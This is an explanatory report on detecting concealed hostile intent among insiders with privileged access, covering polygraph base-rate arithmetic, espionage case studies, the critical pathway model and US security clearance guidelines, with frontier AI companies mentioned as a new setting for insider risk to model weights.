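# Detecting concealed intent in people with privileged access to sensitive systems

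## What is being looked for, and why is it so hard to find?

Governments, armed forces and companies give some people access that could do great damage, and they try to work out which of those people mean harm. Names for this practice include personnel security, vetting and insider threat detection. Investigators look into a person's history, finances and foreign ties. Interviewers ask about past conduct, sometimes with a polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while the person answers. Psychologists test personality, and security staff monitor what people do on networks and premises. Most experience with these methods comes from intelligence agencies, weapons laboratories and the military. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the same problem because anyone who copies a model's weights (the learned numbers that make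 up the trained model) can run the model.

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, describe personnel security as an immature discipline compared with cyber security, with many practices that have only a limited basis in evidence. Concealed intent is hard to detect partly because there is little research, and partly because the people who have it are very rare and differ from their colleagues in a state of mind that they hide.

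### Insiders, access and intent

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, including a repair worker with a badge. Britain's National Protective Security Authority, the government's technical authority on the subject, long used the word only for people who exploit their access for unauthorised purposes, or intend to. In 2023 it switched to a definition close to CISA's. Martin and Mercer, who record the change, use their own narrow definition, in which an insider is someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways.

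This report defines an insider as anyone who has, or had, authorised access to an organisation's information, systems, premises or people. This wide definition includes the loyal majority, so we can ask what fraction of insiders are hostile, which would be meaningless if the term covered only hostile people.

Far fewer people have privileged access than are insiders. Privileged access lets one person copy, alter, disable or release something whose loss would do serious harm. At a pathogen laboratory, the receptionist and the technician who can open the freezer are both insiders, but only the technician has privileged access. Job titles are a poor guide to who has it, because people keep old permissions when they change posts. Martin and Mercer add that those who mean harm may deliberately acquire more access than their role requires.

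Concealed intent is a plan or settled willingness to misuse access, kept hidden from the organisation. The motive is the person's reason for the misuse, such as money, loyalty to another country, or resentment. CISA's examples tend to involve resentment, such as staff who want to "get even" over a missed promotion or a dismissal. CISA's scheme also covers unintended harm, such as when a careless employee sends a confidential document to the wrong address, but that employee has no plan to hide.

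Disposition, motive, intention and act are separate stages, though discussions of insiders often conflate them. An engineer who has always borne grudges has a disposition, a lasting tendency that many of her loyal colleagues share. She acquires a motive when her manager gives the promotion she expected to someone else. Weeks later she forms an intention when she decides to take the design files to a rival, and she acts on it when she copies them. Most people who bear grudges never make such a decision, and some who do lose their nerve, so evidence of an early stage is weak evidence of a later one.

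The methods provide evidence about different stages. Psychological tests measure dispositions. Vetting examines a person's history, ties and conduct to decide whether to grant or continue access, and it reveals past acts and possible motives such as heavy debts. Monitoring records acts, including preparatory ones. Interviews and polygraph examinations come closest to the intention, but most of their questions concern what the person has already done. Investigators have to infer the intention from behavioural indicators, which are observable acts or circumstances that they treat as signs of raised insider risk, such as unexplained wealth or unusual downloads.

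After allegations of espionage at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, the US Department of Energy asked for a scientific review of lie detection. A National Research Council committee published it as *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The committee pointed out that tests before employment infer future conduct from a very different kind of past conduct, and asked whether drug use, or lying about it, predicts spying. Questions about the past can also be unclear. An employee asked "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" may not know whether a remark to her husband counts, and may believe she is lying when her answer is factually true. The committee saw no sign that any agency had clear and stable criteria for judging such answers.

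### Joining to do harm, and turning later

Some people join an organisation in order to harm it. Their intention exists when they apply, so an entry check could in principle detect it. A background investigation may expose a false history or a hidden tie, and an interviewer can ask about an intention the applicant is already concealing. Others join in good faith and turn years later, after a debt, an insult, a change of conviction or an approach from a foreign intelligence officer. No entry check can detect an intention they have not yet formed. It can only help forecast, from their disposition and circumstances, whether they might turn. Detecting the intention once it forms depends on methods used during employment, such as monitoring, reports from colleagues, repeat interviews and continuous vetting, which replaces reinvestigation every several years with ongoing automated record checks.

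Martin and Mercer say that most known harmful insiders turned after joining, and that deliberate infiltration is less common but does happen. Some insiders continue to do harm after they leave, using knowledge or access they still have. If most insiders do turn after joining, a system that puts most of its effort into the hiring decision is misdirecting it. But the known cases include only people who were caught, and they may well understate infiltration, since a professionally trained infiltrator is presumably harder to find than an angry administrator. Martin and Mercer also expect the greatest potential for harm to come from insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside party, such as a foreign intelligence service, which can coach them in how to stay hidden.

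### The arithmetic of a rare target

Suppose a test scores every employee for apparent hostility. Its usefulness depends first on the base rate, the share of the people examined who have the hostile intent sought. The test's sensitivity is the share of truly hostile people it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of innocent people it flags. An investigator with a list of flagged people wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of them who are truly hostile.

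Whoever runs the test has to choose a threshold, the score at which a person fails. Lowering the threshold catches more hostile people but also fails more innocent ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under that curve, called the accuracy index A, is the probability that a randomly chosen hostile person scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. A is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1.0 for a perfect test. The share of people the test judges correctly also depends on the threshold and the base rate, so an A of 0.90 does not mean that the test is right about 90 percent of people.

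The National Research Council worked an example with A = 0.90, a better figure than its committee thought anyone should expect of a polygraph. An agency tests 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies, and sets the threshold to catch 80 percent of spies. Eight spies fail and two pass. But 1,598 of the 9,990 innocent employees fail too, a false positive rate of 16 percent. The agency now has 1,606 suspects, and nothing in the test results separates the eight from the others. With base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f*, the general formula is

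positive predictive value = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

which here comes to 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.1598), or half of one percent. About one flagged employee in 200 is a spy.

The results are very different when police test suspects. *The Limits of the Polygraph*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* by people who had worked on the Council's study, gives the example of the same test used on 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. At the same threshold, about 4,000 guilty and 800 innocent people would fail, so 83 percent of those who fail would be guilty, though the article adds that this would still leave reasonable doubt. The test is no better than before. The percentage is higher because the police had already narrowed the field by other means.

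| Who takes the test (A = 0.90) | Sensitivity | Guilty people who fail | Innocent people who fail | Guilty share of those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies | 80 percent | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5 percent |
| 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies | 20 percent | 2 | 39 | 5 percent |
| 10,000 suspects, 5,000 of them guilty | 80 percent | about 4,000 | about 800 | 83 percent |
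| 10,000 suspects, 5,000 of them guilty | 20 percent | about 1,000 | about 19 | 98 percent |

An agency can protect its innocent staff by lowering the test's sensitivity. At 20 percent sensitivity, only 39 innocent employees fail, along with two of the ten spies, so about one flagged person in 20 is a spy. Investigators could work through that list in a few months, but it omits the other eight spies. The test still classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but this is a poor measure of its worth, because an agency that tested nobody and trusted everybody would be right about 99.9 percent of them. Passing also means little at this setting, since 8 of the 9,959 employees who pass are spies, compared with 10 in 10,000 before the test. The National Research Council committee nevertheless encountered a widespread belief among security officials that a person who passes is "cleared".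 The committee thought that a spy like Robert Hanssen, who worked inside the FBI, might easily have passed a series of tests run this way.

A middle setting still flags far more innocent people than guilty ones. *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the National Academies study, gives the number of innocent people flagged for each guilty one. With one spy per thousand staff, 50 percent sensitivity and an accuracy index (A) of 0.90, that number is 70. It rises to 232 at A = 0.80 and 545 at A = 0.60. The base rate matters far more. If A stays at 0.90 but one person in ten is guilty, the number falls from 70 to 0.63. For half the people on the agency's list to be spies at 80 percent sensitivity, the test would have to flag only 8 of the 9,990 innocent employees, a false positive rate two hundred times lower than the one in the example.

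The committee warned readers not to take its numbers literally, because they rest on the simplest common model of how scores are distributed. Its report gives 1,598 innocent people in one place and 1,664 in another for the same case. But the orders of magnitude should hold under any credible model, and the committee stressed that the conclusion covers any procedure of similar accuracy. The same arithmetic applies to an interview, a personality test or a computer program that scores network activity.

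### Testing the suspects again

The natural response is to retest the people who failed. If each new test has the same error rates as the first, and errors are independent, so that being misjudged on one test doesn't make a person more likely to be misjudged on the next, then each retest flags 80 percent of the remaining spies and 16 percent of the remaining innocent people. About 6 spies and 256 innocent employees are left after the second test, and about 5 spies and 41 innocent employees after the third.

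This improves on the single test at 20 percent sensitivity, which left nearly the same number of innocent people on the list and only two spies. But half the spies are no longer on the list, and the odds are still eight to one that an employee who has failed three tests in a row is innocent. Each failure multiplies the odds of guilt by five (0.80 divided by 0.16), so three failures raise them from 1:999 to 125:999. Guilt becomes more likely than innocence only after five failures, and by then only about three of the ten spies remain on the list.

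The agency could instead give everyone all three tests and investigate anyone who fails at least one. This would flag nearly all ten spies, but also about four in ten innocent employees, or some 4,070 people.

Real errors are seldom independent, so repeating the test helps much less. Some innocent people react strongly to the questions every time they hear them. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people may respond much as liars do if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe them guilty, and neither condition goes away between tests. The employee who was unsure whether her remark to her husband counted will be unsure again. Suppose that 500 of the 1,598 would fail every time and the rest failed by chance. Three rounds would then leave about 515 innocent employees on the list instead of 41, and roughly one person in a hundred on it would be a spy. A spy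 who stays calm, or who has learned to control his responses, is also likely to pass the second test for the same reason he passed the first.

Assessments become more dependent on one another when examiners know the earlier result. The National Research Council notes that examiners who see their predecessors' judgments will tend to agree with them, which makes the process look more consistent but probably makes the final decision less accurate. Switching methods helps only if the new method draws on new information, and only to that extent. If the investigator, the psychologist and the interviewer have all read about the same divorce and the same debts, their three unfavourable opinions provide little more evidence than one would.

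Medicine can screen for rare diseases with mediocre tests because a better test follows, such as a biopsy after a mammogram. The committee knew of no test more accurate than the polygraph that could serve as a second stage in security screening, and it found no serious research on combining methods in sequence. Agencies use a detailed investigation as the second stage. As the committee understood the process at the Department of Energy, that investigation almost always cleared employees who had admitted nothing during the examination. Most of them were surely innocent, but a spy who failed the test and admitted nothing could also expect to be cleared.

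### Nobody knows who got away

The ten spies in the example are the committee's assumption, and no agency knows how many it actually has. The committee wrote that actual base rates are "never known for any type of screening situation" and offered only rough bounds. It put the share of people in US security agencies who were major security threats at almost certainly far below 1 percent, even if there were ten times as many as the press had reported. The base rate also depends on the offence. Careless talk about classified matters at home is probably far more common than espionage, so a test that seems hopeless for finding spies may seem quite good if its users count every indiscretion as a hit.

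Miss rates are even harder to measure, because someone has to identify the hostile people a method passed, and they stay hidden, recorded as loyal staff. Martin and Mercer conclude that organisations systematically underestimate insider activity because they treat a lack of evidence as evidence that nothing is wrong.

The gap distorts figures that look solid. *Insider Threat* (2024), from the US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), cites a report in which 80 percent of known US spies had shown behaviour of security concern. That figure covers only spies who were caught, and the behaviour may have given some of them away. If for every ten known spies there were ten undetected ones who had shown no such behaviour, the share would fall to 40 percent. Hindsight may also inflate the figure, since investigators reviewing a convicted spy's file know what they hope to find. The statistic also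 leaves out how many innocent employees behave in the same way. If one in ten does, then in the agency of 10,000 the behaviour picks out about 1,000 innocent people along with at most eight spies.

In a laboratory, researchers can know exactly who is lying because they tell some volunteers to commit a mock crime and lie about it. But these lies are assigned, and a volunteer who fails the test loses little. Field studies have real stakes but no certain record of who lied, so many rely on outcomes that the examination itself helped to produce. Examiners press people who fail, some of them confess, and the confessions count as proof that the test was right. When a liar passes, the examination ends and no one records the error. Defectors and foreign archives sometimes identify one of these liars decades later, but no one can tell what share they identify.

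## What do known cases show about motives and warning signs?

Research on motives and warning signs has to rely on cases of spies who were caught. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has a long-running collection of such cases. The US Defense Department set up the centre in 1986, after learning that the Navy radioman John Walker had spied for about 20 years. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) used the collection to study 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences.

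### Motives since 1947

Herbig's information comes mostly from newspapers, biographies and published case histories. Her 209 people include some who defected, died or pleaded guilty to lesser charges, if there was clear evidence that they spied or tried to. She groups them by when their espionage or attempt began. Over many years, several coders used a codebook to record each person's motives and rank them where there was more than one, but they interviewed nobody. Herbig calls the ranking subjective. For some offenders, the only evidence of motive was what they said after their arrest, when spies tend to see their past intentions favorably.

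| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Money was the only or main motive | 44 percent | 63 percent | 37 percent |
| Divided loyalties were the only or main motive | 22 percent | 18 percent | 35 percent |
| Disgruntlement was the only or main motive | 17 percent | 7 percent | 15 percent |
| Volunteered | 51 percent | 64 percent | 59 percent |
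| Passed information to someone | 91 percent | 61 percent | 72 percent |
| Received no payment (where known) | 35 percent | 60 percent | 68 percent |

Herbig's summary gives different figures for the most recent group, with 28 percent for money and 22 percent for divided loyalties, by which she means putting another country or cause before the United States. These percentages are shares of the 134 motives that coders recorded for the 67 people in the group, many of whom had more than one. Counted by person, 37 of the 67 (55 percent) had money among their motives and 30 (45 percent) had divided loyalties.

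A single case can also involve several motives. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who collected information for a Chinese official, befriended Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon. Kuo paid for restaurants, gambling and trips to Las Vegas, and raised the prospect of a consulting job after Bergersen left government. Bergersen was taking money, but he was also obliging a friend and planning his next career, and he believed that his information was going to Taiwan, not China.

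Since 1990, money seems to have become less common as a motive and divided loyalties more common. Herbig thinks that easier travel and communication have helped people keep up foreign ties, and that more people with such ties now hold sensitive jobs. But she counted a wider range of offences than earlier studies did, including leaks to the press, breaches of export controls and acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Classic espionage, in which someone passes secrets to a foreign government, fell from 95 percent of cases in the 1980s to 78 percent in the latest group. Some of the apparent change in motives may therefore come from changes in what prosecutors charge and researchers count.

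Volunteers may also make up a larger share of known spies than of all spies, because they may be easier to catch. Of the 66 recent offenders for whom Herbig had information on recruitment, 39 volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited 16, and friends or relatives recruited 11. Volunteers most often began by contacting an embassy, and the FBI watches the entrances of the embassies they are most likely to approach. Recruits have professional help from the start. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), an earlier study of 150 American spies, found that all but one of the people recruited by a foreign service succeeded in passing information, while the authorities stopped a quarter of the whole sample at the first attempt.

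Recent spies who received no payment may still have wanted money. The 68 percent figure covers the 50 people whose payment Herbig could establish. Across all three periods she counted 94 unpaid offenders, and the authorities stopped 46 of them before they could deliver anything. Only 24 acted from ideology or divided loyalties without seeking money.

Herbig's data end in 2015. A more recent case combines volunteering with a political motive. In May 2025 the US Justice Department charged an information technology specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency with trying to give secrets to a friendly foreign government. Prosecutors alleged that the specialist, who worked with the agency's insider threat division, made the offer himself by email and wrote that he did not share the values of the administration in office.

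### Crises before the act

Herbig also recorded events in the offenders' lives shortly before they began spying. She draws on an account in which tension builds over months until a smaller event prompts the person to act. For example, a man going through a divorce may be coping until another lawyer's bill arrives, and then see spying as the solution to his immediate problem.

Her figures on crises cover all 209 people, not only the recent ones. A third had reportedly had trouble with debt, 10 percent had marital problems, 10 percent had begun an affair, 9 percent had recently separated or divorced, and 3 percent had lost a relative or close friend. One person can appear in several categories. Immediate triggers appeared less often. Eight percent had a financial emergency, 8 percent had a conflict at work or with another person, and 2 percent had a separation or divorce. While spying, 21 percent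 showed unexplained wealth.

Much of this information is missing, and people count as having had no crisis if no source mentions one, so the true shares could be a good deal higher. On the other hand, journalists who write about spies look for debts and divorces because these help to explain the story, which could inflate the shares.

*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), a second PERSEREC study, examined 83 people who removed Defense Department material without permission and were arrested after November 1985 and convicted by the end of 2017. Two researchers coded each case separately from public sources, and a third settled disagreements. Money was again the most common motive, present in 40 of the 79 cases with a known motive, ahead of ideology with 25. But only 9 of the 83 people had been unable or unwilling to pay their debts, and only 21 showed any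 of the financial warning signs in the government's clearance guidelines. The researchers concluded that the motive was greed rather than debt. Herbig's looser category, "trouble with debt", fits three times as large a share of a similar population. An agency that wanted to use debt as a warning sign would first have to decide whether to count any trouble with debt or only debts that people can't or won't pay.

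### When the intention formed

The case collections support Martin and Mercer's view that most known harmful insiders turned after joining. Jaros and colleagues found nine people who had sought a particular job in order to take material, and no evidence of this for the other 74. The count of nine may overstate infiltration, because the category included people who refused a promotion to keep their access, and who could have turned years after joining. Herbig and Wiskoff also concluded that very few people apply for access to secrets intending to spy.

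Britain's *Insider Data Collection Study* (2013) found a similar pattern in more than 120 cases from public and private organisations. The study, by the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, forerunner of the National Protective Security Authority, covered corruption of internal processes as well as disclosure of secrets. Only 6 percent of the offenders joined intending to abuse their access. About three quarters decided to do so by themselves after joining, and outsiders recruited or exploited 15 percent. The study also listed behaviour that colleagues could have seen at work, such as unusual copying and repeated security breaches.

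Project Slammer, which US intelligence agencies began in the 1980s, interviewed spies in prison. Its 1990 progress report describes people who had come to see espionage as the only way out of a personal difficulty and who did not think of themselves as bad. Such interviews can reveal states of mind that newspaper reports cannot, but the prisoners were explaining their own actions, and desperation is easier to talk about than a decision made calmly in advance.

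The low counts of infiltrators may leave out those who have not been caught. Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when the Defense Intelligence Agency hired her in 1985, and she became the agency's leading analyst on Cuba before her arrest 16 years later.

Edward Snowden doesn't fit either category well. He worked for years in and around US intelligence, came to oppose its surveillance programmes, and in 2013 gave journalists thousands of classified documents. He told the *South China Morning Post* that he had taken his last post, with a contractor to the National Security Agency, for the access it gave him. By that account, he formed his intention after entering the profession but before joining that employer. Checks on people who move between organisations therefore matter even if almost nobody enters the profession to do harm.

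### What colleagues noticed

In 32 of the 83 cases that Jaros and colleagues studied, someone noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest, and in 23 of those someone reported it. Twenty-one offenders had told a friend, colleague, relative or online acquaintance what they were doing. Public records don't show that anyone noticed anything in the other 51 cases, either because there was nothing to see or because the press never learned of it.

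Admitting the theft to someone is a much stronger warning sign than a divorce, because hardly any loyal employee does it. But the admission helps only if the listener reports it. Herbig describes a 1994 PERSEREC poll in which respondents split evenly between those who would immediately report a colleague for breaking security rules and those who would first advise the colleague to stop. In later focus groups, employees said they would overcome their reluctance if the behaviour was serious and clearly connected to security. PERSEREC then drew up a shorter list of things to report, such as a colleague keeping classified papers at home. Drinking, absence from work and marital trouble have a much weaker connection to security.

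People may not do what they promise in a focus group. Jack Teixeira, a young airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023, largely to impress its members. His superiors had seen him taking notes on intelligence unrelated to his job, which was plainly relevant to security, and had told him to stop. The Air Force's inspector general later found that some of them had deliberately kept the full details from security officials, partly because they feared the officials would overreact.

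Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, broke into a supervisor's computer and obtained sensitive information. The FBI accepted his explanation that he had wanted to demonstrate a weakness in the system. Plenty of loyal technical staff test systems without asking, so the explanation was not absurd. The FBI would have had to look more closely at his other conduct to distinguish him from them.

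### The critical pathway model

The critical pathway model is the best-known attempt to put such signs in order. Shaw and Sellers set it out in 2015 in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, after reviewing case reports and earlier research. In the model, risk grows as four elements accumulate, roughly in this order: personal predispositions, stressors, concerning behaviours, and problematic responses by the organisation. Shaw and Sellers add that only a small minority of people with the predispositions ever commit a hostile act, and that good management can stop someone from progressing towards one.

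The career of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to the Soviet Union and then Russia, shows how the steps are meant to connect.

*Predispositions* are lasting features a person brings to the job, such as psychiatric or medical problems, poor social skills, a record of breaking rules, or ties to an adversary. Ames, for example, had an alcoholic father, had failed at college, and had been arrested three times by his early twenties. He also had a record of alcohol-related offences from before and after he joined the CIA.

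*Stressors* are changes at home, at work or in a person's finances that take effort to adjust to. By 1985 Ames was going through a divorce, had a new partner with expensive tastes, and was in debt. That April he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered information for money. Many of his colleagues had also been through divorces, but according to the model, such pressures most affect people who already have the predispositions.

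*Concerning behaviours* are actions that managers and colleagues can observe, such as security violations, rule-breaking or unreported foreign contacts. Colleagues knew that Ames drank heavily, and in the 1970s he had left a briefcase of classified material on a New York subway train. He later paid 540,000 dollars in cash for a house, but his new wealth came from the espionage, so it could help to stop him only after the damage had begun.

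*Problematic organisational responses* include ignoring the signs and handling them so badly that the risk rises. In 1994, the Senate Intelligence Committee described how the CIA had tolerated Ames's drinking and poor work for years. A colleague reported his unexplained wealth in 1989, but the CIA's inquiry into his finances moved slowly and stopped for long periods. He also passed two polygraphs while spying. The FBI arrested him in February 1994.

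Harsh responses can also do harm. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose company fired him for spying on its executives' messages. He attacked the company's systems several years later, and said afterwards that his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him. In one study they cite, dismissed employees were responsible for more than 80 percent of insider sabotage incidents against critical infrastructure systems. This may be the most useful part of the model for managers, because employers have far more control over how they treat employees than over employees' childhoods.

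The model fits Ames well, but it's less clear what case wouldn't fit. Its diagram includes eight kinds of concerning behaviour, and Shaw and Sellers apply the same scheme to Benedict Arnold's treason in 1780, Chelsea Manning's leaks and a mass shooting at the Washington Navy Yard. The fourth element, a problematic response, includes inaction, so it will be present in nearly every case where an insider succeeded. A later summary for CREST, a British research centre on security threats, adds the steps by which insiders carry out their plans. This addition describes known cases more fully but doesn't make the model easier to refute.

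Shaw and Sellers seem to force Montes's case to fit their model. They point to her childhood summers in Puerto Rico, a father who supported independence for the island, and a student year in Madrid. The concerning behaviours they list include leaving an urgent Pentagon meeting during a crisis and alienating colleagues. But most analysts who have studied abroad and annoyed a few colleagues are loyal. A colleague reported a suspicion about her in 1996, but an investigator interviewed her, found her answers satisfactory and did not pursue the matter for four years.

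Shaw and Sellers also write that "Normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts." Nobody could establish this by studying only offenders. How researchers gather information also affects what they find. In a 2010 study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 20 of 24 convicted American spies had difficulties with alcohol. Jaros and colleagues, who relied on public sources, found signs of alcohol problems in only 12 of their 83 cases.

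### How much a sign tells an investigator

These studies report how many spies showed a sign, but an agency also needs to know how many loyal employees show it. The likelihood ratio is the share of spies who show the sign divided by the share of loyal employees who show it, and it is the factor by which the sign multiplies the odds that a person is a spy. A sign that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and doesn't help identify spies, however many of them show it.

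This table uses the earlier example of an agency with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and Herbig's figures for debt and for recent separation or divorce. The shares for loyal staff are assumptions.

| Sign | Share of spies | Assumed share of loyal staff | Spies with the sign | Loyal staff with the sign | Spies among all who show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble with debt | 33 percent | 10 percent | about 3 | 999 | 0.33 percent |
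| Trouble with debt | 33 percent | 33 percent | about 3 | 3,297 | 0.10 percent |
| Recent separation or divorce | 9 percent | 2 percent | about 1 | 200 | 0.45 percent |
| Both, if debt is at 10 percent and the two are unrelated | 3 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.3 | 20 | 1.5 percent |

In the second row, knowing that someone is in debt doesn't help the agency, because the chance that they are a spy is still one in a thousand, the same as for any employee. Divorce is the stronger sign, but far fewer spies show it, and an agency that relied on it would miss nine in ten. Combining the two, as the critical pathway model recommends, shortens the list to about 20 people, but the list will probably contain no spy. The last row is also too favourable, because divorces cause debts and the two signs often reflect the same event.

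Long checklists also make warning signs seem more telling than they are. The 80 percent figure that DISA cites for known spies also appears in Herbig and Wiskoff's study, where it is the share of spies who had shown at least one of the concerns in the clearance guidelines. Jaros and colleagues found at least one of ten threat-assessment signs in 78 percent of their cases. But if a checklist had ten unrelated items and each fit one loyal employee in ten, 65 percent of loyal employees would show at least one. Some of the signs that Jaros and colleagues used, such as planning a theft or talking about it, are much rarer than one in ten among innocent people, but the combined figure counts them the same as a bad year at work.

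Shaw and Sellers cite another 2010 study in which 92 percent of insiders had been through at least one negative event at work before they handed over secrets, such as a poor performance review, a stressful environment or trouble with other people. Most of their loyal colleagues had probably been through at least one such event too.

Offenders also have to be compared with the population they come from. Men make up 91 percent of Herbig's most recent offenders and half of the general population, but she notes that they hold about four times as many of the jobs with access to secrets as women do. If 80 percent of the people with access are men, knowing that one of them is male multiplies the odds that he is a spy by only about 1.1. Similarly, almost half of the service members in the study by Jaros and colleagues belonged to the Army because it is the largest service.

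Herbig and Wiskoff made one such comparison. Naturalised citizens were 17 percent of their spies and 3.8 percent of the US population, a ratio of about 4.5. But they used the whole population rather than people with access to secrets. The history of spy hunts also gives some reason to think that investigators look harder at immigrants, and if they do, they will catch a larger share of immigrant spies than of other spies. Even taken at face value, the ratio is a poor basis for suspicion. If the staff of the agency of 10,000 matched the population, it would have about 380 loyal naturalised citizens and fewer than two who spied. Herbig and Wiskoff recognised the general problem, writing that because the guideline concerns are so common among people with clearances, "these factors cannot by themselves predict espionage."

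Studies with a comparison group are scarce. In a pilot, the developers of the critical pathway model used it to score three groups. People known to be loyal averaged 14.8, people referred for investigation averaged 27.0, and known offenders averaged 51.7. The order is encouraging, but averages don't show how much the groups overlap. Because offenders are rare, even a small overlap would leave them far outnumbered by loyal staff with similar scores. The comparison also favored the model, because investigators had already searched the offenders' lives for exactly the things it counts. A fairer test would use only information recorded before any investigation began, mix offenders with loyal colleagues who had similar jobs and access, and keep the scorers from knowing which was which.

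## What does a security clearance investigation examine, and does it reveal hidden motives?

A security clearance is a government's formal decision to trust someone with secrets or a sensitive post. In the United States, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles 85 percent of these decisions. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025) reports more than 2.6 million background investigations for the fiscal year and about 722,800 adjudications, in which an official decides what the findings mean. Luckey, Stebbins and colleagues trace the process to the Second World War in *Assessing Continuous Evaluation Approaches for Insider Threats* (2019).

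### One applicant, from form to decision

Suppose a defence contractor wants to hire an engineer for a job that requires a Top Secret clearance. She has a brother in Istanbul and $30,000 of debt from a divorce, and she smoked cannabis as a student. RAND, a research organisation, divides the clearance process into six steps, from a conditional job offer to enrolment in continuous vetting.

After the offer, the contractor sponsors her for a clearance and she fills in a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, finances, drug use and criminal record. The government has used the same three forms for over 30 years. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform across the government, describes a single, simpler replacement in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), but agencies collected only a little over 300 of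 the new forms between April and June 2026.

Investigators then compare her answers with police, court, credit, school and employment records. For a Top Secret clearance, an investigator also interviews her and talks to people who know her, including some she did not name. If her credit report includes a loan she left off the form, the investigator asks her why. In the same quarter, DCSA's Top Secret investigations took an average of 82 days.

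A new hire may well start work before the investigation ends. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), about 80 percent of workers don't have to wait for a final decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data. Officials let them begin based on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick checks. A trained infiltrator with a spotless record would be among the first allowed to start, though starting work does not always mean seeing classified information.

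The results also depend on how carefully the investigators work. In 2014 the US Justice Department accused USIS, then the largest private company doing these investigations, of submitting at least 665,000 cases to the government as complete without doing the quality reviews it had promised.

### The thirteen guidelines

An adjudicator, who usually doesn't meet the applicant, reads the file and decides whether to grant the clearance. The *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), a directive the Director of National Intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent, set the criteria for the whole executive branch. Under each of the 13 guidelines, adjudicators use conduct or circumstances they can learn about as a proxy for something they can't observe.

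| Guideline | What adjudicators look at | What it is a proxy for |
|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance | Support for espionage, sabotage, terrorism or sedition | Disloyalty |
| B. Foreign influence | Relatives, friends, property or business abroad | Divided loyalty, or exposure to foreign pressure |
| C. Foreign preference | Seeking a foreign government post, hiding a foreign passport | Loyalty to another country |
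| D. Sexual behaviour | Criminal, compulsive or compromising conduct | Openness to blackmail, poor judgement |
| E. Personal conduct | Lies, omissions, refusal to cooperate, rule-breaking | Dishonesty, openness to blackmail |
| F. Finances | Unpaid debts, unexplained wealth | Openness to bribery, poor self-control, or crime already under way |
| G. Alcohol | Drink-driving, drinking at work, binges | Poor self-control |
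| H. Drugs | Illegal use, misuse of prescriptions | Impaired judgement, unwillingness to follow rules |
| I. Psychological conditions | Erratic or deceitful behaviour, a clinician's opinion | Unreliability |
| J. Criminal conduct | Offences, with or without a conviction | Willingness to break the law |
| K. Protected information | Past security violations | Future carelessness or misuse |
| L. Outside activities | Work for foreign or other outside interests | Conflict of interest |
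| M. Information technology | Unauthorised access to systems | Willingness to misuse access |

Guidelines A, K and M come closest to the acts a security agency fears. Most of the others concern pressures on a person, or a general tendency to be careless or break rules. The debt guideline combines several theories. A person who needs money may sell secrets to get it, a person who ignores bills may also ignore security rules, and a person with unexplained wealth may already have sold something. These theories apply to different people, and the adjudicator may not be able to tell from the file which one fits.

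The Security Executive Agent acknowledges that there is "no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." These include supporting acts against the United States and associating with people who commit them. An applicant who has come to sympathise with a hostile government but has told nobody would show none of these indicators.

Under the "whole-person concept", adjudicators weigh favourable and unfavourable information together to reach what the directive calls "an overall common sense judgment", rather than adding up points. They consider nine factors, including how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was, why they did it, whether they have changed and whether someone could use it to pressure them. If doubt remains, adjudicators must refuse the clearance.

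The engineer would probably get her clearance. The guidelines treat divorce as a cause of debt largely outside a person's control, which can excuse the debt if she has acted responsibly since, for example by keeping to a repayment plan. Her cannabis use was long ago. The adjudicator would think harder about her brother, considering where he lives, what he does and whether a foreign service might try to reach her through him. An applicant with the same history would probably be refused if he had ignored his creditors and hidden his brother's job.

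Hiding a fact can therefore harm an application more than the fact itself. Applicants who refuse to answer an investigator's lawful questions fully and truthfully are normally denied a clearance, while promptly correcting a false or incomplete answer, before being confronted about it, counts in their favour. This gives people a strong reason to disclose facts that investigators might find anyway, but it gives a spy no reason to disclose a plan that exists only in his head.

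Thirty-nine agencies use a service that automates decisions in simpler vetting cases, so staff don't have to review them by hand. This makes sense if the goal is to find debts and arrests, since those cases have none, but it offers no protection against someone whose cover story produces a simple case.

### Positive vetting and its British successor

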